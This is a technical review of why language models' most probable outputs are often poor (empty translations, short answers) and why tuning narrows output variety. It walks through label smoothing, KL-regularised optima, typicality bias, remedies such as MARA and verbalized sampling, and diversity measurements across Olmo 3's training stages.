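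Part of the cause was *label smoothing*, a common technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident by training it to give some probability, here 10%, to tokens other than the correct one. For German to English, smoothing lowered the average log-probability of each token in a human translation from −0.40 to −0.51, which over 20 tokens adds up to a fall from −8.0 to −10.2. The log-probability of an empty translation fell only from −8.9 to −9.4, so smoothing made it more probable than a 20-token human translation. Even without smoothing, 43% of the outputs were empty.

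Shi and colleagues traced much of the remaining problem to the token that ends a sentence. A model uses the same end token after five words as after 50, so what it learns about stopping at one length can carry over to others, including length zero. When they gave each length its own end token, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German to English, and the average probability of an empty translation fell from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 20 trillion. They also exempted the new end tokens from label smoothing, but that can't explain most of the change, since turning smoothing off had a much smaller effect.

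This is strong evidence of a learning error, because the translations in the training data stayed the same. But the outputs were still only 74% as long as the human translations overall, so many were probably too short.

When they kept only the most common half of the translation lengths for each source length, the share of empty English-to-German outputs fell from 42.5% to 1%. They attribute the drop to the model being less uncertain about length. This result is harder to interpret, because the filter probably also removed many truncated translations, which Yoshida thinks teach a model that a translation may stop at any point.

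Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, changed how the model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities. The usual function, softmax, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. They used a function called entmax, which can:

$$p_i=\left[1+\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i-\tau)\right]_+^2$$

$z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the brackets turn negative values into zero, and $\tau$ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For scores of 0, −1 and −6, softmax gives probabilities of 0.730, 0.268 and 0.002, while entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and exactly 0. Translation models trained with entmax rarely gave the empty translation any probability. So models can learn to rule out empty translations if their output function can assign zero probability.

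Adding junk to the training data has the opposite effect. Yoshida cites an experiment by Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), who added training examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. When 1% of the examples were copies, beam search of width 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points. With 10%, accuracy fell by more than half for every method they tested except greedy decoding. A perfect model of such data would also give the copies a high probability, so this experiment supports the distractor explanation as directly as the end-token experiment supports learning error.

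### Following the modes from truth to output

With real text, nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can't tell how much each stage of training contributes to a bad mode. In *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) therefore invented a language with seven tokens and sequences of at most ten tokens. It has about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to rank exactly. They tracked the most probable sequences from the true distribution to a training set drawn from it, then to a model trained on that set, and then to the outputs of beam search and plain sampling.

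To compare two stages, they define the *mode recovery cost*:

$$O_k(p\,\|\,q)=\min\{k' : S_k(p)\subseteq S_{k'}(q)\}$$

$S_k(p)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable sequences under $p$. The cost is how far down the ranking under $q$ one must go to find all of them. If the two most probable sequences under $p$ rank first and 40th under $q$, the cost for $k=2$ is 40.

The controlled training experiments used three kinds of true distribution. In the first, each token depended on the earlier ones according to a random neural network. In the second, every sequence had a random probability unrelated to its content. The third was a mixture of the two, meant to resemble real text, which has patterns but also exceptions.

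Some of the true modes were already missing from the training set, especially with the mixture. This is unavoidable when even the most probable sequences are rare. A sequence with a probability of one in a million has a 61% chance of never appearing among 500,000 samples, the size of one of their training sets. The model trained on the mixture missed many more of the true modes, even among the few most probable sequences. The model trained on the purely patterned distribution sometimes recovered the true modes better than its training data did, partly because it favored short sequences, as the true distribution did. Beam search and sampling also missed the model's own modes most often when it had been trained on the mixture.

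These experiments show that a trained model can fail to recover the true modes even when the data contains no junk. They don't test whether the true modes of human text are good, because the sequences had no meaning and the true modes counted as correct by definition. The models were also small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current language models.

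### Why generalizing could spoil the mode

A training set usually contains only one continuation of any long text, but a model must learn how likely all the others are. *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) argues that this need to generalize is what produces bad modes. To make predictions for new texts, a model has to treat different contexts as alike and combine what followed them. It might group "He painted the old" with "She looked at the colorful", because "house" and "fence" can follow both. If "sky" often follows the second, the model will also give it some probability after the first, where it fits badly.

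Such errors multiply over a long text. If 2% of the probability at every step goes to tokens that don't fit, a good 100-token text loses 87% of its probability, while an empty line loses at most 2%. Label smoothing has a similar effect.

Eikema doubts that the rival explanations are sufficient. Grammar correction shows that models can have good modes, and Shi and colleagues still found empty modes after removing empty examples, so noise of that kind can't be the only cause. However, Eikema's position paper reports no experiments. The best support for its idea that models treat different situations too much alike comes from other work. The shared end token is one example, and another is the student in Pipis and colleagues' experiments that couldn't tell the possible steps apart.

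### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Exact searches of newer models are hard to find. The largest models that Yoshida and colleagues searched have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the mode only in theory. In Talwar and colleagues' experiment, the newer Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers, which is an indirect sign that the problem persists.

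A better test would train student models only on translations sampled from an existing model, with many translations of each sentence and the empty ones discarded. A perfect student's mode would then be the existing model's most probable non-empty translation, which exact search can find for short sentences. Any empty mode in a student would be a learning error. If Eikema is right, these errors should become rarer as the students see more translations of each sentence, and should be most common for sentences that weren't in the training data.

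The researchers could then put back a known share of empty translations. For a perfect student, they could calculate the share at which each mode should become empty. Poor learning would explain any mode that became empty below that share, and the junk would explain the rest. To test Meister and colleagues' explanation, people could rate the modes of students that had learned well from the clean data. If they still rated these modes worse than typical samples, neither junk nor poor learning could be the reason.

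## Whether the tuning objective or the raters cause mode collapse

Preference tuning usually improves a model's likely answers, but it also tends to reduce their number. The GPT-4 sonnets that nearly all began with "Upon" are an example of this mode collapse. One explanation is that the training objective favors a narrow set of answers no matter who supplies the ratings. Another is that people prefer text that sounds familiar, so a model that learns their preferences writes more of it. Both explanations start from a formula for the distribution that would score best under the tuning objective.

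### The distribution that tuning aims for

The tuning objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the tuned model to the reference model. For a single prompt, the best possible distribution is

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward multiplies each output's original probability, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the multipliers differ more.

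Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing out the divergence from the tuned model to $p^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p^*)=\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[r]$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p^*)$$

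The left side is the tuning objective. On the right, only the last term depends on the tuned model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the tuned model equals $p^*$. We can therefore look at $p^*$ to see how varied a perfectly tuned model would be.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the penalty, the optimal model always produces the sequence with the highest reward. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, though nobody wants a model that can tell only the best joke. With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence from the reward, and $p^*$ as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with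 keeping tuned models fluent and varied.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. These probabilities are above zero at the optimum, but some can be so small that the model almost never produces those outputs.

### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

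GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue that the penalty often fails to preserve variety. When we compare two outputs, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two jokes are equally likely under the reference model, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta=0.01$, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring joke are $e^{10}$ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. With $\beta=0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, they are about $10^{43}$ to 1. In Bayesian terms, when $\beta$ is small, a slight difference in score acts as overwhelming evidence. A reward model will rarely give two good jokes exactly the same score, so a perfectly tuned model would tell one of them almost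 every time.

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds match the reference model's, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is usual in math training, where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to use one correct method as another, the optimal tuned model is too. Perfect tuning would remove wrong answers without narrowing the choice among correct ones, but it wouldn't make a rare correct method more common relative to the others.

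When two outputs differ in both reward and original probability, $\beta$ determines which is more likely in the optimum. In one of their simulations, an output with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as an output with a reward of 1. The two are equally likely in the optimum at $\beta\approx0.132$, and the higher-reward output becomes more likely as $\beta$ falls below that value. At $\beta=0.01$, it is about ten billion times as likely as the other.

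### Why reversing the penalty doesn't cure this

The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, is often thought to favor narrow distributions, and some researchers have replaced it with $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}})$. The reversed penalty becomes infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to any output the reference model can produce, so it seems likely to preserve variety.

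This reputation comes from fitting simple models to complicated targets. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks, minimizing the divergence from the model to the target puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing the divergence from the target to the model stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to match the target will do so in either case. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore ask which target each penalty implies. For the reversed penalty it is

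$$p^*_{\text{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. With equal rewards, the odds are again those of the reference model. With unequal rewards, the result is less extreme than before but can still be lopsided. These are the odds when a model has only two possible answers, equally likely before tuning, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9:

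| $\beta$ | Usual penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The reversed penalty prevents the model from dropping an answer entirely but does little to discourage making it rare. At $\beta=0.01$, cutting the worse answer from 50% to 5% adds about 0.008 to the penalty and 0.045 to the expected reward.

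Reversing the penalty therefore helps with small reward gaps but does nothing for rare answers that are as good as common ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about changing the divergence. They argue that researchers have largely overlooked alternatives to the usual divergence as a way to stop reinforcement learning from lowering pass@k.

### How tuning exaggerates a majority

In practice, rewards often come from people who disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens to their disagreements. A standard reward model learns scores whose difference equals the log odds that a rater picks one response over the other. If 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is $\log 4$, about 1.39. Putting this gap into the formula for the optimum,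 with A and B equally likely at the start, gives

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\log 4}{\beta}\right)=4^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this ratio is $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. Developers typically use values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. Reproducing the raters' 80:20 split would require $\beta=1$. Even a 55:45 split between two synonyms, which might reflect hardly any preference, becomes 88:12 at $\beta=0.1$.

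Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the minority prefers another style, the tuned model has lost something people wanted. If the minority clicked the wrong button, following the majority removes errors, much as a low temperature removed blunders from the chess models. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error.

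Their remedy, *soft preference learning*, splits the KL penalty into two parts. The divergence from the tuned model to the reference model equals the average surprisal of the tuned model's outputs under the reference model, minus the tuned model's entropy. Normally, $\beta$ sets the weight of both parts. Giving the entropy its own weight $\eta$ changes the optimum to

$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

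so developers can keep a model varied without also tying it more closely to the reference model. With $\eta=1$, the raters' 80:20 split survives, apart from the influence of the reference model. Compared with the usual optimum, this works like a higher temperature applied to whole sequences, the reverse of the sharpening in power sampling.

Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. A conventionally tuned version often reused the name "Dr. Amelia" when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor. Raising the ordinary temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced strings of garbled tokens. Soft preference learning with a whole-sequence temperature of 2 gave similar variety with much less damage. The best results came from values of $\eta$ between the usual setting and 1, because quality declined when the entropy had too much weight.

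### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the raters' preferences have been taken as a fair measure of quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they aren't, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found, for example, that people come to like things they have seen often and judge easily read statements as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in the ratings *typicality bias*. They use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

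$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs, and checked whether people rated the more typical response as more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using the base version of GLM 4.5.

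A positive $\alpha$ sharpens the reference model. Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$p^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right)=p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good responses, tuning raises each original probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6, so two equally good responses that the reference model produces in a 60:40 ratio appear in a ratio of about 92:8 after tuning. This is the power distribution that Karan and Du sampled from, but here the sharpening is an unintended effect of the ratings.

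The example shows how the mechanism works, but putting the HelpSteer estimates into the formula doesn't give a realistic exponent. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. For 100-token responses, the average is a hundredth of the total, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.0057. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is then 1.06, and 60:40 becomes 61:39. At $\beta=0.01$ it is 1.57, and 60:40 becomes 65:35. Long responses often differ in probability by far more than 60:40, so even mild sharpening may matter, but the data don't establish an exponent anywhere near 6.

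Typicality is also hard to separate from quality. When two responses are equally correct, the clearer or better organized one may be both more probable and more helpful. Part of the estimated bias could then be a reasonable preference for good writing.

AI raters may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that when AI judges seem to prefer their own writing, they prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. But it also finds that tuning makes a model's own writing more predictable while barely increasing its preference for predictable text as a judge. This is some evidence against a simple feedback loop in which each generation of tuned models rates the next more narrowly. Reward models may have a narrower form of the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that they may favor the styles of model families whose outputs are common in preference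 data, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The exponent in the formula depends on $\alpha/\beta$, and so on both the raters' bias and the objective. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 but a $\beta$ of 1, the 60:40 ratio would become only 65:35. Zhang and colleagues accordingly present typicality bias as both a cause in its own right and something that worsens the algorithm's effects.

### Collapse with no raters

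Models can also collapse without human raters. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either a 1 or a 2 and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model had favored from the start. Typicality bias can't explain this, since a program assigned the rewards. The objective's optimum doesn't fully explain it either, because a model at the optimum would keep its original odds between 1 and 2. Unless those odds were already extreme, the training process must have added to the collapse.

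One reason, according to Dymetman, is that a real model may be unable to represent the optimum. When every output is either right or wrong and $\beta$ is very small, the optimum is almost the same as the reference model with the wrong outputs removed. It may be much easier for a model to produce one right output reliably than to produce all of them in the same proportions as the reference model.

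In a toy example, the outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model being tuned chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't reliably produce 0, 1, 0, but it can produce 0, 0, 0 by copying each symbol. At $\beta=0.2$, the tuned model gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences made of a single repeated symbol, and at $\beta=0.1$ it gave 97% to 0, 0, 0 alone. The ideal distribution gives about 49% to the six correct sequences whose middle symbol is different.

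In this example, reversing the divergence between the model and its target helps, but reversing the penalty does not. Minimizing the divergence from the ideal distribution to the model kept the outputs much more varied, but only about 39% were correct, up from 35% before tuning. Language models are far more flexible than this toy model, so the example shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how much of it occurs in practice.

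Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the steps that training takes on the way to the optimum. Suppose training follows the gradient of the expected reward, with no KL penalty, and can adjust each outcome's probability separately. Then the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

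where $a_i$ is the *advantage* of outcome $i$, its reward minus the model's current average reward. If two outcomes are equally good, they have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger push because the model produces it more often.

Suppose a model starts with two good answers at 6% and 4% and one bad answer at 90%. Once training has cut the bad answer to 1%, the formula gives the good answers probabilities of about 91% and 8%. The first good answer was 1.5 times as likely as the second and is now about 12 times as likely, although their rewards were equal throughout.

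Sinha and colleagues also trained an agent on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent reached both early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of the runs went to the one with 35 paths. In a language model, the same effect would favor an answer that the model can express in many ways.

They overstate the result when they write that it holds even with a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's odds, and if training reached the optimum, those odds would return. But with a small $\beta$ the pull is weak, and developers may stop training long before it has much effect.

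### Changing the rewards

If the target is too narrow, developers can change the rewards to define a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose *mode anchored reward augmentation*, or MARA. Among the outputs whose reward exceeds a chosen threshold, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, $z$. It then gives every output $y$ above the threshold a new reward:

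$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The extra reward exactly offsets the output's lower original probability, so all outputs above the threshold are equally likely in the new optimum. At $\beta=0.01$, a method that the reference model uses one-fifteenth as often as the anchor gets an extra reward of only 0.027.

Many runs with MARA produced the two numbers about equally often when the task was to produce a 1 or a 2. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues counted how many meaningfully different answers Qwen3-1.7B gave per prompt. The model averaged 4.01 before tuning, 3.96 after ordinary training with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA, and 4.62 with MARA and the reversed penalty combined, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model, but GRPO had barely reduced the number of different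 answers, so there was little collapse for MARA to repair.

MARA seems safer with a reliable checker than with a learned reward model. The KL penalty normally keeps improbable nonsense rare even when the reward model scores it too highly. MARA removes this protection for everything above the threshold, so each piece of high-scoring nonsense becomes as likely as a good answer, and there may be many more ways to write such nonsense than to write a good answer.

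Sinha and colleagues instead divide the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, which they call *inverse probability scaling*. In practice, they estimate the probability from a group of attempts. Suppose six of eight attempts give answer A, two give answer B, and both answers are correct, with a reward of 1. Each A then gets $1/0.75\approx1.33$ and each B gets $1/0.25=4$, so both answers get a total of 8. Without scaling, A would get 6 and B would get 2. In theory, scaling leads to a model that produces each outcome in proportion to its reward.

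The gains were large on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which models must give many different explanations of the same observations. Compared with GRPO, inverse probability scaling raised the share of valid explanations that the model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. But the method was sensitive to its settings. On the causal graphs, doubling the group size from 16 to 32 and changing nothing else lowered the best result from 44% to 26%.

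Both teams also tested their remedies on designing drug-like molecules, using the program REINVENT as a baseline. MARA raised the number of good molecules found in one task from 6,569 to 6,834. Sinha and colleagues report a much larger gain in another task, from 1 to 1,478, but their baseline failed to find 100 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on a task of the same name, REINVENT found 100 after about 1,430 evaluations. The setups may differ, but an unusually weak baseline could explain much of the gain.

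Inverse probability scaling also works only when outcomes repeat. If a model writes eight different stories, each has an estimated probability of one in eight, so the scaling leaves their relative rewards unchanged. Someone would first have to decide which stories count as the same. Because outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards, many mediocre answers can also together appear more often than a few excellent ones, unless the mediocre answers' rewards are close to zero.

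### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues change the prompt rather than the model. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee along with the probability of each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a stock joke when the user requests one joke but a varied set when the user requests a distribution. Users can also ask for responses with probabilities below a stated limit, and lower limits produced more variety.

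When the researchers asked for a story that starts "Without a goodbye," all three of their examples from ordinary prompting began with a woman called Elara vanishing. Verbalized sampling produced a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at a dance. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4:

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | Verbalized sampling |
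|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list brought nearly all of the benefit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found this more generally when they compared verbalized sampling with a request for as many answers as possible. Their measure, *diversity coverage*, adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the best possible total. For 50 answers to open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% with the list request and 9.1% with the original verbalized sampling prompt, while GPT-4o scored 11.0% and 7.3%. Adding the request for probabilities to their own list prompt gave similar or worse results, except for a slight gain for Llama on simple questions.

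Zhang and colleagues made a slightly different comparison. They asked for five creative pieces at a time and found that more capable models benefited more, while Liu and colleagues asked for every answer the model could think of. Still, the stated probabilities don't seem to produce the variety. Answers were also shorter and scored lower when models had to list them all instead of giving one at a time. Averaged across 18 models, their length fell from 49.3 to 17.1 on a set of open-ended questions. On a larger set, average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on the reward model's scale, and answers near the end of a list tended to be worse.

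The success of such prompts shows that a tuned model can still write varied answers, but not why it stopped doing so by default. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) similarly found, in about 1.1 million poems by 16 open models, that the models repeated themselves on common forms and topics but came close to human variety when the request was unusual. Some variety may be harder to reach by prompting alone. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some of a tuned model's layers with those from before tuning, which added variety even on top of verbalized sampling.

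### How to tell the causes apart

The experiment with 1s and 2s shows that models can collapse without raters, but not how much raters contribute when they do supply the rewards. One could measure this with questions that have many equally good short answers, such as a request to name a US state. For each pair of answers, researchers would compare the log odds in the reference model with the log odds after tuning. If typicality bias were the only influence, the formula gives

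$$\log\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Plotting one against the other would produce a straight line with a slope above 1. Random differences in reward would scatter the points around the line and make some rare answers common.

A steep slope alone wouldn't show that the raters were responsible, because training can make common answers more likely even if the raters don't favor them. The researchers should tune the same model three times with the same $\beta$. In the first run, a program would give every correct state a reward of 1, so any slope above 1 would come from training. The second run would use a reward model based on human ratings. The third would use that reward model after subtracting its estimated preference for typical text. If the slope were higher in the second run than in the first and fell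 again in the third, typicality bias would be the best explanation for the difference.

Researchers could also train a second reward model on fresh ratings. If tuning then settled on different states, chance differences in the scores would have decided the winners. If it chose California and Texas both times, the more likely cause would be raters' shared preference for the familiar. Neither result would explain why models lose some variety earlier, when developers first train them on example answers, before anyone has compared responses.

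## How far tuned models narrow, and at which stage

Training on example answers can narrow a model more than preference tuning does, although an early report attributed the narrowing to preference tuning. Developers usually start with this training, called *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the base model learns to imitate good answers to many requests. Preference tuning comes next, often using a reward model in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

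*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same source text and across different source texts, but made no meaningful difference for instruction following. This account of the results comes from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

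Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) had already described examples. When asked whether bugs are real, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When asked for a random number up to 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became garbled. When the author rewrote part of a reply midway, the model usually returned to almost the same ending.

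The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but the author later learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and added a correction. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It also found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, and some cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. These few prompts can't show which stage usually narrows models most, but they do show that supervised fine-tuning alone can cause severe collapse.

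### How to measure variety

Many studies measure how alike the answers to a prompt are by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The studies average it over all pairs of answers.

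Another approach is to sort the answers by idea and count the ideas. A plain count treats a rare idea like a common one, so researchers often exponentiate the entropy of the distribution over ideas instead, as with the branching factor. If 20 answers split evenly between two ideas, the effective number of ideas is 2. If 19 answers share one idea and the last has the other, it is 1.22.

Neither number tells us how much variety there should be. For that, Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people, using the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

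$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

If people split evenly between yes and no, two of their answers match half the time. If a model says yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so the ratio is $R=0.82/0.5=1.64$. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and below 1 means it is too varied. But the ratio doesn't depend on which answers are common. If 90% of people say yes and the model says no 90% of the time, $R$ is still 1.

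These measures can disagree because they respond to different things. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes one tuned model whose stories had much more varied wording than the base model's, with a score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Yet the stories themselves were more similar, as the average embedding distance between them (1 minus their similarity) fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

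Embeddings can also show a gain in variety where a count of ideas doesn't. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. But the share of answers that the labeling model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to around 40%, which makes the count of ideas less reliable.

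### Sameness within and across models

The best-known recent measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. At a temperature of 1 with mild truncation, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2.

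Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of 1,250 metaphors about time and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver."

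Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same request are bound to be more alike than answers to unrelated ones, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Using responses from 43 of the original models, the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling rule meant to add variety. So the models did converge, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* calls that comparison a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

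River metaphors appeared in 90.2% of the responses from the 43 models, thieves in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%. The rest were spread over many rarer images, so the metaphors don't form two groups of ideas either. The responses are more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the models do produce alternatives without special prompting. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this famous example probably overstates the problem.

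People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same requests, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Seeing what each stage of training does requires copies of a model from before and after that stage. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released such copies, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them, each with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including math, programming, summaries and stories, and measured the average embedding distance between the answers.

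The developers trained three kinds of model from the same base. The Think models learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct models learned to answer directly from examples with more varied sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization, which fits a model to comparisons without a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

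| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both full recipes, but preference optimization also had a large effect when there was still variety to lose. The Instruct models were fine-tuned from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of the variety, and the Instruct models regained some of it. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader mix of examples, which is plausible, though the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning.

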